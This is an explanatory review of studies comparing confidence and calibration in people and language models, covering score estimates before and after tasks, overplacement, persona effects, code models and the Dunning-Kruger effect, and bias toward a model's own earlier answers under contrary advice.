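Most of the evidence that people improve after doing a task comes from confidence in single answers. *Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016) analyzed data from 39 people who judged 200 times which of two circles contained more dots. Their confidence predicted whether they were right only when they stated it after a trial rather than before. It was also better calibrated afterward, but people were no less overconfident on average. In *But I Was So Sure!* (Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń, 2016), people decided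 whether a word solved an anagram, and their confidence tracked accuracy more closely when they gave it after deciding.

Results for whole sets of answers are more mixed. In *The Role of Answer Justification in Multiple-Choice Testing*, Clark, Rivers and Overono (2025) asked students to estimate their score before and after a geology test. Forty students who took an ordinary test overestimated their score by 9 percentage points before and underestimated it by 1 point after. Another 39, who had to justify each answer, underestimated their score by 5 points before and 3 points after, a change that could easily be due to chance.

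In *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, Otomo and Kawachi (2026) had 26 people estimate their accuracy over sets of five visual trials. A person's estimates rose and fell with their accuracy from set to set only when they made the estimates afterward. People were underconfident both before and after the trials, but less so afterward.

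### Football games and the Oscars

In the two forecasting studies, Cash and colleagues asked people and models for estimated totals only after they had made their predictions, so the studies have no earlier estimates to compare. Each week for ten weeks, about 50 new people predicted the National Football League games, and each chatbot predicted them once. For the Oscars, people and chatbots chose among five nominees in each of nine categories the day before the ceremony.

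In these studies, calibration error is the absolute difference between a judge's estimated and actual totals, averaged over judges. It differs from the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Task | Judge | People or runs | Correct | Estimate | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | People | 502 | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points | 0.52 |
| Football | ChatGPT-3.5 | 9 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points | 0.55 |
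| Football | Bard | 10 | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points | 0.60 |
| Oscars | People | 106 | 3.65 of 9 | 4.29 | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Oscars | ChatGPT-3.5 | 15 | 5.20 of 9 | 5.83 | 1.30 | 0.75 |
| Oscars | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 15 | 6.13 of 9 | 6.13 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The chatbots did at least as well as people here, but there is very little data. ChatGPT's AUROC of 0.75 comes from 135 predictions about nine awards. If the chatbot chose the same film in most runs, one surprise winner could change the result considerably.

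These AUROCs pool the answers of everyone in a group. Cash and colleagues also used the more common method of calculating one AUROC per person and averaging them, but those averages are probably inflated. Each person in the football study made about 15 predictions, so luck alone would give individual AUROCs a standard deviation of about 0.16 around 0.5. Replacing every such value x below 0.5 with 1 − x would give a mean and standard deviation close to the published 0.62 and 0.11. The software package Cash and colleagues used, pROC, makes this replacement by default.

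The inflation weakens Cash and colleagues' suggestion that chatbots compare better with people in forecasting than in tasks where a feeling of knowing helps. This pattern was clearest in the individual averages. They call the suggestion highly speculative, partly because they ran the forecasting studies first, with older models.

### The sketch game

In the sketch game, 164 people had 15 seconds to guess what each drawing showed. Five amateur artists had drawn the same 25 words, spending 20 seconds on each, and each player saw one artist's set. After five practice sketches with the answers supplied, players predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. They then guessed those 20 without feedback, rated their confidence in each guess, and estimated how many they had gotten right. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played 30 times in May and June 2024.

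| Judge | Expected | Correct | Estimated afterward | Error before | Error after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 2.95 | 2.36 | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 | 1.47 | 3.67 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.10 | 13.47 | 0.74 |

People's average error in estimating their scores was a fifth lower after the game than before it. ChatGPT was better calibrated than people before the game but worse calibrated afterward. Gemini got fewer than one sketch in 20 right, then raised its estimate of its score by more than four.

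ChatGPT's confidence in single guesses separated right from wrong ones about as well as people's did, so it had information about its mistakes. It could have used those confidence figures, which were in the same conversation, to estimate the total, yet its estimate went up. Gemini may also have had such information, but its AUROC is based on only about 28 correct guesses out of 600.

### Two trivia quizzes

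The trivia studies had 110 people each, and each of four models took each quiz 100 times. Cash and colleagues wrote the questions so that neither people nor models could easily look up the answers. One quiz covered popular culture and asked, for example, whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (the number was 69). The other covered an unnamed American university, including its sports teams' grades, course ratings and bookstore prices, and used data that were not online. Every question had two options, so guessing would get half of them right.

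| Quiz | Judge | Expected | Correct | Estimated afterward | Error before | Error after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular culture (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 3.51 | 3.72 | 0.50 |
| | GPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 3.39 | 3.42 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 4.94 | 6.65 | 0.62 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 2.15 | 1.44 | 0.65 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 2.50 | 2.07 | 0.48 |
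| University (30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 | 4.84 | 4.28 | 0.52 |
| | GPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 | 6.39 | 6.62 | 0.54 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 1.57 | 3.58 | 0.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 | 1.08 | 1.50 | 0.52 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 | 3.98 | 3.64 | 0.54 |

Before the popular culture quiz, people's average prediction of their score was nearly right, but afterward their average estimate was 9.7 out of 22, below the 11 expected from guessing. They had rated their confidence in each answer on a scale that started at 50%, so their ratings implied at least 11 right answers. Gigerenzer and his colleagues described this gap between confidence in single answers and estimates for whole sets. People may have counted the answers they thought they knew and forgotten that about half of their guesses would also be right.

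The quiz also gave people very little to learn from. They got 52% right, and their scores varied no more than they would by luck alone. Their failure to improve therefore does not show that people cannot learn from doing a task.

On the university quiz, people's estimates moved closer to their actual scores after the task. The averages are close to Trent Cash's example in the press release, in which people expect 18 right answers, get 15 and afterward estimate about 16. But the reduction in average error, from 4.84 to 4.28, was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast interview, Daniel Oppenheimer said that people's estimates become "much better calibrated" after a task. The three studies support a more modest claim, since people's calibration clearly improved in one, may have improved in another and did not improve in the third.

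Haiku's average error fell significantly on both quizzes, and Sonnet's fell on one. Cash and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that Haiku is an exception, but the press release does not mention it.

### Learning from the task or drifting in one direction

A smaller error after a task does not necessarily mean that anyone learned from it. People lowered their average estimate in all three studies and Haiku lowered its estimate in both of its studies, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs every time. Whether a shift in a fixed direction reduces the error depends on whether the first estimate was too high or too low. Sonnet's estimate rose by about one question on each quiz. It moved closer to its actual score on the popular culture quiz, where it had started two questions too low, but overshot its score on the university quiz.

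A better test of learning is whether the judges who scored higher also gave higher estimates. Cash and colleagues do not report this correlation, but one can calculate it from their standard deviations (SD) and t-tests:

SD of differences = average difference × √(number of judges) ÷ t

correlation = (SD of scores² + SD of estimates² − SD of differences²) ÷ (2 × SD of scores × SD of estimates)

In the sketch game, people's estimates correlated with their scores at 0.30 before they played and 0.37 afterward. So people had some idea of how well they had done, but they already had most of it after the five practice sketches, before the game began. ChatGPT's correlations were about 0.3 before and 0.2 afterward, but these are based on only 30 games and are too uncertain to interpret.

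On the two quizzes, the correlations after the task were between −0.20 and 0.11 for people and all four models. Haiku's were −0.17 and −0.05. Its calibration improved because it gave lower estimates in general, but they did not reflect which runs had gone well. The same was true of people on the university quiz. This is weaker evidence of a lack of insight for models than for people, because runs of the same model differ largely by chance.

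The models' estimates after the tasks also resemble the nearly constant ones that Xu and colleagues found in some models. ChatGPT estimated that it had got 80%, 78% and 76% right on the three tasks, but its actual scores were 63%, 63% and 54%. Gemini estimated 72%, 75% and 67%, although its accuracy ranged from 5% to 56%.

It is unclear why three of the models raised their estimates. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that models tend to favor their own answers, which would have this effect. But the three models made their first estimate before seeing the questions, unlike in Xu and colleagues' answer-free method (AFCE). The change could therefore come from reading the questions, answering them or writing down a confidence for each. Asking for another estimate after the model reads the questions but before it answers would help separate these causes.

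### Which sketches people and ChatGPT found hard

Cash and colleagues also averaged confidence for each of the 20 words in the sketch game. ChatGPT's averages correlated with people's at 0.88, and Gemini's at 0.48. ChatGPT and people also tended to get the same words right (a correlation of 0.87) and to be overconfident about the same ones (0.91). A person playing the game would therefore learn little from ChatGPT's confidence ratings, because their own would usually be similar.

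On Sun and colleagues' reasoning questions, by contrast, people's and models' confidence correlated at only 0.08. Much of the difference may come from averaging. Suppose a fifth of the variation in single confidence ratings comes from the sketch and the rest from differences between judges. Two judges' ratings would then correlate at 0.2, but the average ratings of two groups of 30 judges would correlate at 0.88. Sun and colleagues probably compared single ratings, so the two results could differ even if people and models agreed equally well in both experiments.

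Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Cash and colleagues also averaged their trivia results. On the popular culture quiz, people's average confidence correlated with ChatGPT's at only 0.17 and with Sonnet's at 0.46. On the university quiz, the correlations with the four models ranged from 0.46 to 0.71.

The source of the difficulty probably matters too. A sketch is hard mostly because of what is visible in the drawing, so a misleading picture of an owl will mislead both people and models. On the university quiz, both could rely on common assumptions, for example about which teams get good grades. Judgments on a question about home runs or about who influenced a novelist depend more on what a person happens to have read or what a model was trained on, and these usually differ.

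All these comparisons involve few items. With 20 words, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.72 to 0.95. For the correlation of 0.17 on the popular culture quiz, it runs from about −0.27 to 0.55. The two results differ, but researchers would need many more items to find out why.

### A hundred runs of the same model

Cash and colleagues compared 110 people with 100 runs of each model, but each model's runs are like one participant answering the same questions 100 times. More runs give a more precise average for those 22 or 30 questions, but don't show how the model would do on other trivia. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that the runs are not independent and that this may bias their statistical tests.

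When estimating their scores before the popular culture quiz, people and GPT-4o were each off by about 3.5 questions on average, which Cash and colleagues count as equal calibration. But some people expected far too many right answers and others far too few, so their average estimate was nearly right. GPT-4o expected about 17 every time, which was 3.3 too high on average. A single estimate from either would be about equally far off, but averaging many estimates would help only with people.

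The researchers typed every conversation into the ordinary chat websites with the default settings. This is how most people use chatbots, but it makes the studies hard to repeat because companies change the models behind these sites. Even during the football study, ChatGPT would not read the spreadsheet in the last week, so its results cover nine weeks instead of ten.

Cash and colleagues suggest that their results are unlikely to depend on the particular models, since they used several generations over a year and a half and saw no clear improvement. But they tested no two generations on the same task, so they could have missed an improvement.

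### Tests of later models

No published study seems to have repeated these experiments with newer models. Kale's comparison of confidence in single answers, described earlier, suggests the result might now be different, because models in 2026 were usually better calibrated after answering than before. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) also tested ten models on factual multiple-choice questions and found that, without special training, the confidence they stated before answering was essentially unrelated to whether they answered correctly.

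A model's ability to judge its answers after a task may also do little to guide its choices beforehand. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) measured how well 20 models could tell their right answers from their wrong ones afterward, and how often they chose to answer directly when they had other options, such as asking for a hint. The two measures were only weakly correlated (r = 0.17), although 20 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. GPT-5.4 judged its answers well afterward but still answered directly 98.6% of the time.

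In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks, in which models had to change the code of existing software. Before the work, GPT-5.2-Codex overestimated its chance of success by 35 percentage points, Gemini 3 Pro by 77 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 37. Afterward the gaps were 39, 55 and 34 points. AUROCs were slightly lower afterward for all three models, but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. The later estimates came from a separate copy of the model that inspected the finished code, so they do not show what a model learns from doing the work.

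Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates during the work. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). Claude became more cautious, but its caution did not identify the failures, which again shows that a falling estimate is not enough to demonstrate learning.

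Models do seem to learn more when they can see the results of their actions. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, carry out 100 household tasks in a simulated home. After each action, the models saw an image and a description of their surroundings, and the simulator sometimes made an action fail. Before starting, the models generally expected to complete nearly everything. By the end, all eight judged the outcome more accurately than they had predicted it, though they still tended to overestimate how much they had done.

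Their confidence in these judgments also rose, and the ECE after the task was still between 9 and 35 points. Some mistakes came from misreading the evidence. In one case the simulator made a model drop a piece of bread it was supposed to eat. The model took its empty hand as a sign that it had eaten the bread, which was still visible on the floor.

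## Comparing oneself with others, and answering as someone else

The experiments described so far compared a model's confidence with its own results. Overplacement, or overrating one's rank, also depends on how others did. Psychologists ask people about others who took the same test, but it is unclear who the others should be for a language model. Xu and colleagues had the model play the others, in roles such as an expert or a layman. Their results show that a model's estimate depends on the kind of person it is about, but they do not show that models overplace themselves.

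### How psychologists measure overplacement

Moore and Healy calculated overplacement from each student's estimates for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant:

overplacement = (estimate of own score − estimate of other's score) − (own score − other's score)

Suppose a student thinks she got 7 questions right and another person got 5, but the real scores are 8 and 7. She underestimates her own score by one point, yet she overplaces herself by one point because she thinks she leads by two points and really leads by one. Subtracting the real lead from the believed one keeps good students from counting as overconfident just for knowing that they are good.

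By this measure, the students overplaced themselves by 0.48 points on easy quizzes and underplaced themselves by 1.36 points on hard ones. On medium quizzes, the error was 0.04 points. Before the quizzes, they had expected the same average score for themselves and the other person (5.36), so the errors arose only after they took the quizzes.

The students treated their own results as weak evidence about other people. Each additional point a student scored raised their estimate of their own score by 0.86 points and their estimate of the other person's score by 0.31, with difficulty and prior expectations held constant. Moore and Small (2007) report that errors in comparing oneself with others grow when people learn exactly how they did and shrink when they learn how others did.

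### Who are the others?

A model could compare itself with people, other models or copies of itself, and the right answer would differ for each. On the reasoning questions that Sun and colleagues gave to people and models, o1 got 81% right and people got 66%, so o1 would overplace itself relative to people only if it claimed a lead of more than 15 points. It should expect to tie with a copy of itself. Sun and colleagues already had the scores needed to measure overplacement and would only have had to ask people and models to estimate each other's results.

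Some researchers have looked for overconfidence without using test scores, by asking models about their opponents in a game. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) found that both models in a debate often expect to win, though they can't both be right.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Players who expect careful reasoning from their opponents should pick low numbers, and if everyone reasons perfectly, they all pick 0. Kim told the models that they were playing against humans, other AI models or "AI models like you". Of the 28 models, 21 picked lower numbers against AI models than against humans. Their median pick was 0 against AI models and 20 against humans, and their average was 5.4 against other AI models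 and 3.7 against models like themselves. Kim concludes that these models consider themselves more rational than other AI models, and other AI models more rational than humans.

The first part of this conclusion is doubtful. If all players think exactly alike, they will pick the same number, and 0 is the only number that equals two thirds of itself. The words "like you" therefore give a model a logical reason to pick 0, even if it considers all AI models equally rational. The low opinion of humans may also be accurate. Kim notes that people most often pick numbers between about 22 and 33. Two thirds of that range is about 15 to 22, so 20 is a good choice against them.

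A model's self-assessment can also look too high or too low depending on whose judgment researchers compare it with. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), models assessed the risk of doing business with various merchants, then rated their own work and one another's. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated its own work 0.31 points lower than the other models did, but 0.20 points higher than a panel of 26 human experts did. GPT-5.1 rated its own work 0.33 points lower than the other models did, but almost the same as the experts did. A model can therefore seem to underrate its work only because other models rate that work higher than experts do. The study tests overestimation rather than overplacement, because it compares several judges' ratings of the same work.

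### Experts, laymen and randomly chosen people

Xu and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o with three kinds of test-taker: an expert in the subject, a layman and a "randomly chosen person". To get a score for each, they told the model to play the part ("You are a ...") and answer the ten-question science quizzes from their main experiment. In a separate prompt, they described a person called A, for example an expert in physics, and asked how many of the ten questions A could answer correctly. As in their answer-free method (AFCE), the model made this estimate without answering the questions. They then calculated:

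score = (estimate for A − accuracy in the role) − (estimate for itself − accuracy as itself)

All three models had positive scores for the expert and negative scores for the layman. For the randomly chosen person, Llama and GPT-4o had clearly negative scores, while Claude's was close to zero. Accuracy was about the same in every role, so nearly all the differences came from the estimates. The paper's introduction states that models consistently expressed lower confidence for the randomly chosen person, which does not fit Claude's result.

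Xu and colleagues call a positive score overplacement. But this formula subtracts one's own figures from the other person's, while Moore and Healy subtract in the opposite order, so the sign is reversed. By Moore and Healy's definition, a positive score for the expert means that the model underplaced itself relative to the expert.

A more serious problem is that the formula has no real expert or layman in it. It uses the model's accuracy while playing an expert as if it were an expert's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 6 out of 10 in every role, and real experts would get 9 and real laymen 3:

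| Test-taker | Model's estimate | Model's score in the role | Real person's score | Xu and colleagues' score | Overplacement by Moore and Healy's formula, with real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 9 | 6 | 9 | +3 | 0 |
| Layman | 3 | 6 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

This model also estimates 6 for itself, so its estimates for everyone are correct. Xu and colleagues' score would still show large errors in both directions, because when accuracy is the same in every role, the score is the estimate for the other person minus the model's estimate for itself.

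Xu and colleagues describe Claude as better calibrated because its score in the comparison with a randomly chosen person was near zero, meaning that it predicted about the same result for that person as for itself. But Claude got 89% of the college biology questions right, and most people would probably do much worse. GPT-4o and Llama predicted a lower result for a random person than for themselves, which was probably more accurate. To check, researchers would only need to give the same quizzes to laymen and experts, whose scores the models have already estimated.

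The wording of the prompts also weakens another conclusion, that expert personas can easily inflate models' confidence. The prompt had the model say what it expected of A, an expert, rather than how confident it was when playing an expert. People can expect a physicist to do well on a physics test without becoming more confident in their own answers. A direct test would be to tell the model that it is an expert and ask how many questions it can answer.

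Researchers also cannot assume that a model stays as accurate when it plays a role. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine models on 27 tasks. Expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in a persona could lower it by almost 30 percentage points. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, although the effect varied with the model, the task and the placement of the persona. Six of Xu and colleagues' nine question sets came from MMLU. If playing a layman made a model less accurate, the layman's overconfidence score would rise even if the model's opinion of laymen had not changed.

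### Gender, race and age

The experiment on demographic groups used more consistent prompts. Xu and colleagues told the model, for example, that it was an Asian woman aged 25 to 39, both when it answered the questions and when it estimated how many it could answer. They combined four races, three genders and four age groups. The outcome was the gap between confidence and accuracy, and again accuracy hardly changed. The table shows for which personas this gap was lowest, meaning that the model was most underconfident:

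| | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | female | female | almost no difference |
| Race | Asian | White and Asian | small differences |
| Age | 18–24 and 55 or over | 18–24 and 55 or over | very small differences |

Llama and Claude were underconfident in every group, while GPT-4o's confidence was close to its accuracy.

Xu and colleagues contradict themselves about race. In the introduction they write that an Asian persona is more confident than other races, but in the detailed results and the conclusion they report the opposite for Llama, and in the detailed results Claude's Asian persona is among its least confident. They also conclude that most models except GPT-4o become underconfident in female, Asian and older roles, but the results for four further models in the appendix make this doubtful. Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B had higher gaps than the two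 Llama models in all groups, which Xu and colleagues interpret as greater demographic bias. But a high gap in every group is a sign of general overconfidence, since bias would appear as differences between the groups. These two models also had the largest calibration errors of the four with AFCE when they played no role.

The results for experts and laymen fit the idea that models' estimates follow stereotypes of competence, although experts do know more than laymen. The lower confidence of female personas also fits a stereotype, which may be that women know less science or that they state their confidence more modestly. The results for race fit less well, because a model that followed the common stereotype that Asian students are good at science should have become more confident in that role, not less.

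The demographic experiment shows that a model's stated confidence can change while its accuracy stays the same. Llama's and Claude's estimates of their own scores changed when one added sentence assigned them an identity. If two chatbots have different role instructions, a difference in their stated confidence may therefore come from the roles. The models date from the first half of 2024, and GPT-4o, the newest of the three main ones, showed little of this effect.

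### Common and rare programming languages

The weakest students in Kruger and Dunning's study overplaced themselves most. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models since at least 2023, when *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* compared several models' confidence with their performance. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (October 2025) tested whether models that are weak at programming overestimate themselves more, and whether a single model does so more in the languages least familiar to it.

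The researchers gave six models multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, for example which kinds of variable begin with a dollar sign in Perl. The models were GPT-4o, o1, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and three smaller ones, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 and Phi-4. The researchers measured absolute confidence by having the model give a figure between 0 and 1 with each answer, and relative confidence by having it choose which of two questions it was more confident of answering correctly. The relative method comes from *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025).

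To turn these choices into a number for each question, the researchers used rating systems for players of competitive games. In the Elo system, known from chess, every question starts with 1,000 points and "wins" when the model prefers it. The expected chance that question i wins against question j is:

P(i wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of j − rating of i) ÷ 400))

A question gains more points for an unexpected win than for an expected one. The researchers then rescaled the final ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. "Relative" here means relative to the model's other questions. The study doesn't compare the model with other test-takers, so it measures overestimation, not overplacement.

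Charts in the paper show the weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, overestimating their accuracy, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. A given model was more overconfident in programming languages where it did badly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, than in Python or JavaScript. The researchers suggest, based on relative confidence, that strong models may even be underconfident.

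That last suggestion probably results from the rescaling. A model's average relative confidence is usually near the middle of the scale, however accurate the model is. If the average is 0.5, a model with 90% accuracy will look underconfident by 40 points and a model with 30% accuracy will look overconfident by 20. Relative confidence can show which questions a model is more confident about, but subtracting accuracy from it is not meaningful.

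The paper's correlations do not support the Dunning-Kruger effect either. The researchers define overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy, but their tables use absolute minus relative confidence. This difference was larger where models were more accurate (a correlation of 0.775), as the researchers acknowledge. Yet they treat higher correlations as a stronger Dunning-Kruger effect, for example when they conclude that training a model on a single language strengthens the effect.

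One table also gives identical correlations and p-values for the comparisons between languages and between models. The p-value of about 0.00000002 is right for 37 languages, but with six models the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.07. The evidence that weaker models overestimate themselves more therefore comes from the charts alone.

### Could regression to the mean explain it?

The researchers leave open whether the pattern has a cognitive cause or is purely statistical. Luck can cause regression to the mean, because a model that does badly on a test by chance will look more overconfident than it is. But luck cannot explain much of this pattern. For 25 of the 37 languages, the researchers had 1,000 questions each, enough to keep the typical random error in accuracy below 2 percentage points. Even for Ceylon, with 90 questions, the error would be about 5 points.

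But regression also occurs whenever confidence is only weakly related to accuracy, as it was for Sun and colleagues' models. The charts would look the same for a model that gave about the same confidence in every language, even if it detected its mistakes equally well in all of them.

The relative confidence data could show whether a model is worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones in programming languages it knows badly, as Kruger and Dunning's explanation implies. One could take all pairs of questions in which the model answered one correctly and the other incorrectly, and count how often it was surer of the correct answer. If this share were lower for COBOL pairs than for Python pairs, that would be evidence of a lack of insight that the regression account does not predict. The researchers themselves suggest a different experiment: training models in several ways and checking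 whether skill and self-assessment always improve together.

### Guessing what other people said

Don Moore has designed a study in which people and models guessed how others had answered survey questions, as contestants do on the American game show *Family Feud*, and then estimated their own performance and that of others. *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* (2026) describes the study on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers collect forecasts of a study's outcome before they release it. Moore listed a separate study, on overprecision, on the same site earlier in 2026.

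Researchers can use the estimates to measure overestimation, overplacement and overprecision on a single task, as Moore and Healy did with students' quizzes. Because people and models both did the task, researchers can also compare estimates of others' scores with the real scores, which Xu and colleagues could not do. Forecasts closed on November 30, 2026, and Moore does not seem to have published the results by early December.

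According to Moore and Healy's theory, people overplace themselves on easy tasks because they know more about their own performance than about anyone else's. A language model may be in the opposite position, since its training text contains a great deal about how people do on tests and perhaps little about how the model itself does. If so, the theory implies that the model's estimate for people should follow the difficulty of the task more closely than its estimate for itself. It would then underplace itself relative to people on easy tasks and overplace itself on hard ones, the reverse of the human pattern. The human pattern could return if the model compared itself with other models, since it may know even less about them than about itself. A comparison of people's overplacement with models' would therefore be hard to interpret unless both had estimated the scores of the same group.

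## Confidence in an answer because it is one's own

In studies of overplacement, a judge assesses two test-takers. Researchers can also test whether judges favor themselves by keeping the answer the same and changing only whose it appears to be. This is hard to do with people, who remember their answers, but it can be done with language models. Two studies have found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. One also found that models give far too much weight to advice that contradicts them. Together, these tendencies may explain why a chatbot can seem stubborn in one conversation and easily swayed in the next.

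### How people remember what they chose

People tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, had 80 students choose one option from each of five pairs, such as two cars, two apartments and two possible roommates. Both options in a pair had the same number of good features and the same number of bad ones. Two days later, in a surprise memory test, the students had to say which option they had chosen and which option each feature belonged to. They attributed more of the good features to the option they remembered choosing than to the other. They did the same with good features that neither option had.

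Fifty students misremembered at least one of their choices, and in these cases they favored the option they wrongly thought they had chosen. In a second experiment, Henkel and Mather gave some students false reminders of their choices and found the same bias. The bias therefore can't come only from how people studied the options before choosing.

People can show choice-supportive bias even when someone else chose for them. Benney and Henkel, in *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, found the bias when people thought someone had picked an option in their best interest, but not when they thought the choice was random. Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, reviewed this research and found solid evidence that people attribute features to the wrong option in recognition tests. The evidence for other errors, such as forgetting the faults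 of the chosen option, was much weaker.

Researchers have adapted such experiments to language models. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models on memory and evaluation tasks and report in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* that models, too, may favor their initial choices. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o changed its stated opinion of Vladimir Putin to match an essay it had just written.

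All of this concerns preferences and opinions, where no option is correct. Overconfidence requires an answer that can be wrong.

### Hiding a model's first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked language models about the latitudes of cities. For example, a model had to choose whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. A second message then gave it advice, supposedly from another language model, and stated that adviser's accuracy, from 50% (no better than guessing) to 100%. The researchers had invented the adviser, so they could decide whether it agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. The model could then keep or change its answer.

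In half of the conditions, the model could see its first answer when it made its final choice. In the other half, the researchers had replaced the answer with "xx". A model's only record of a conversation is the text it receives, so the researchers could measure its confidence in its first answer and then erase that answer. They could not have done this with people, who would remember their answer.

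They measured confidence by token probability, adjusted beforehand to match accuracy as closely as possible. Their main model was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which got about 76% of such questions right. The table shows how often it changed its answer:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
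| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The figure of 12% is calculated from the averages.)

The cases without advice show the bias most clearly. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's average confidence in it was the same both times. When Gemma could see the answer, its confidence rose by 21 percentage points. This increase was not justified, because the answer was a single letter with no reasoning. Gemma could recompute the probabilities behind that letter from the question, so seeing it added no information about the city.

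The bias also appeared in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of the reasoning model o1. o1-preview changed its answer in 42.6% of cases when that answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was shown. Some of this difference may be reasonable. A reasoning model may no longer have access to the work behind its earlier answer, so the answer itself can be evidence, much as people can trust a decision after forgetting the reasons for it.

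### Is it really about ownership?

Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for Gemma's behavior. The first was that it copied its earlier answer without considering the question again. They asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed this wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer. It therefore did consider this easy question again, but the experiment doesn't rule out copying on questions where the model is unsure.

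The second explanation was that text in the conversation outweighs knowledge from training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were also in the conversation. Gemma still changed its answer much less often when the answer was shown (17.2% of cases) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

Finally, they told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 31.3% of cases when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown. As with Henkel and Mather's students, the bias depended on whose choice it appeared to be.

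A careful judge would do the opposite, because another model's answer might contain information that Gemma lacks, whereas Gemma's own letter gives it nothing new. However, the prompt also included a sentence saying that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original prompt had no such sentence about Gemma's. The added sentence may have lowered Gemma's confidence in the other model's answer. A stricter test would use the same sentence in both conditions.

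### Too much weight on contrary advice

Bayes's rule determines how much advice should change a judge's confidence. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. If the model is right, the adviser has a 30% chance of disagreeing. If the model is wrong, the chance is 70%, because there are only two options. The model's confidence should therefore become:

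0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 63%

In this example, Bayes's rule implies that the model's confidence should fall 17 points, from 80% to 63%, and the model should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as the rule implies. Here that would be a drop of 43 points, to 37%, and the model would switch to the adviser's answer.

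The 2.58 is an average of ratios, so cases in which confidence should hardly change can inflate it. The confidence at which Gemma became more likely to keep its answer than to switch is easier to interpret. With two options, a judge should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the judge's own confidence:

| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if confidence was below |
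|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, yet Gemma usually followed this adviser unless its own confidence was above 77%. People make a milder version of this mistake. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, people's choices shifted toward the color a source showed even when the source was labeled 50% reliable.

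When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence rose by only 1.1 times the correct amount. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is especially sensitive to contradiction. They distinguish this from sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's views, because they would expect sycophancy to exaggerate the effect of agreement as well.

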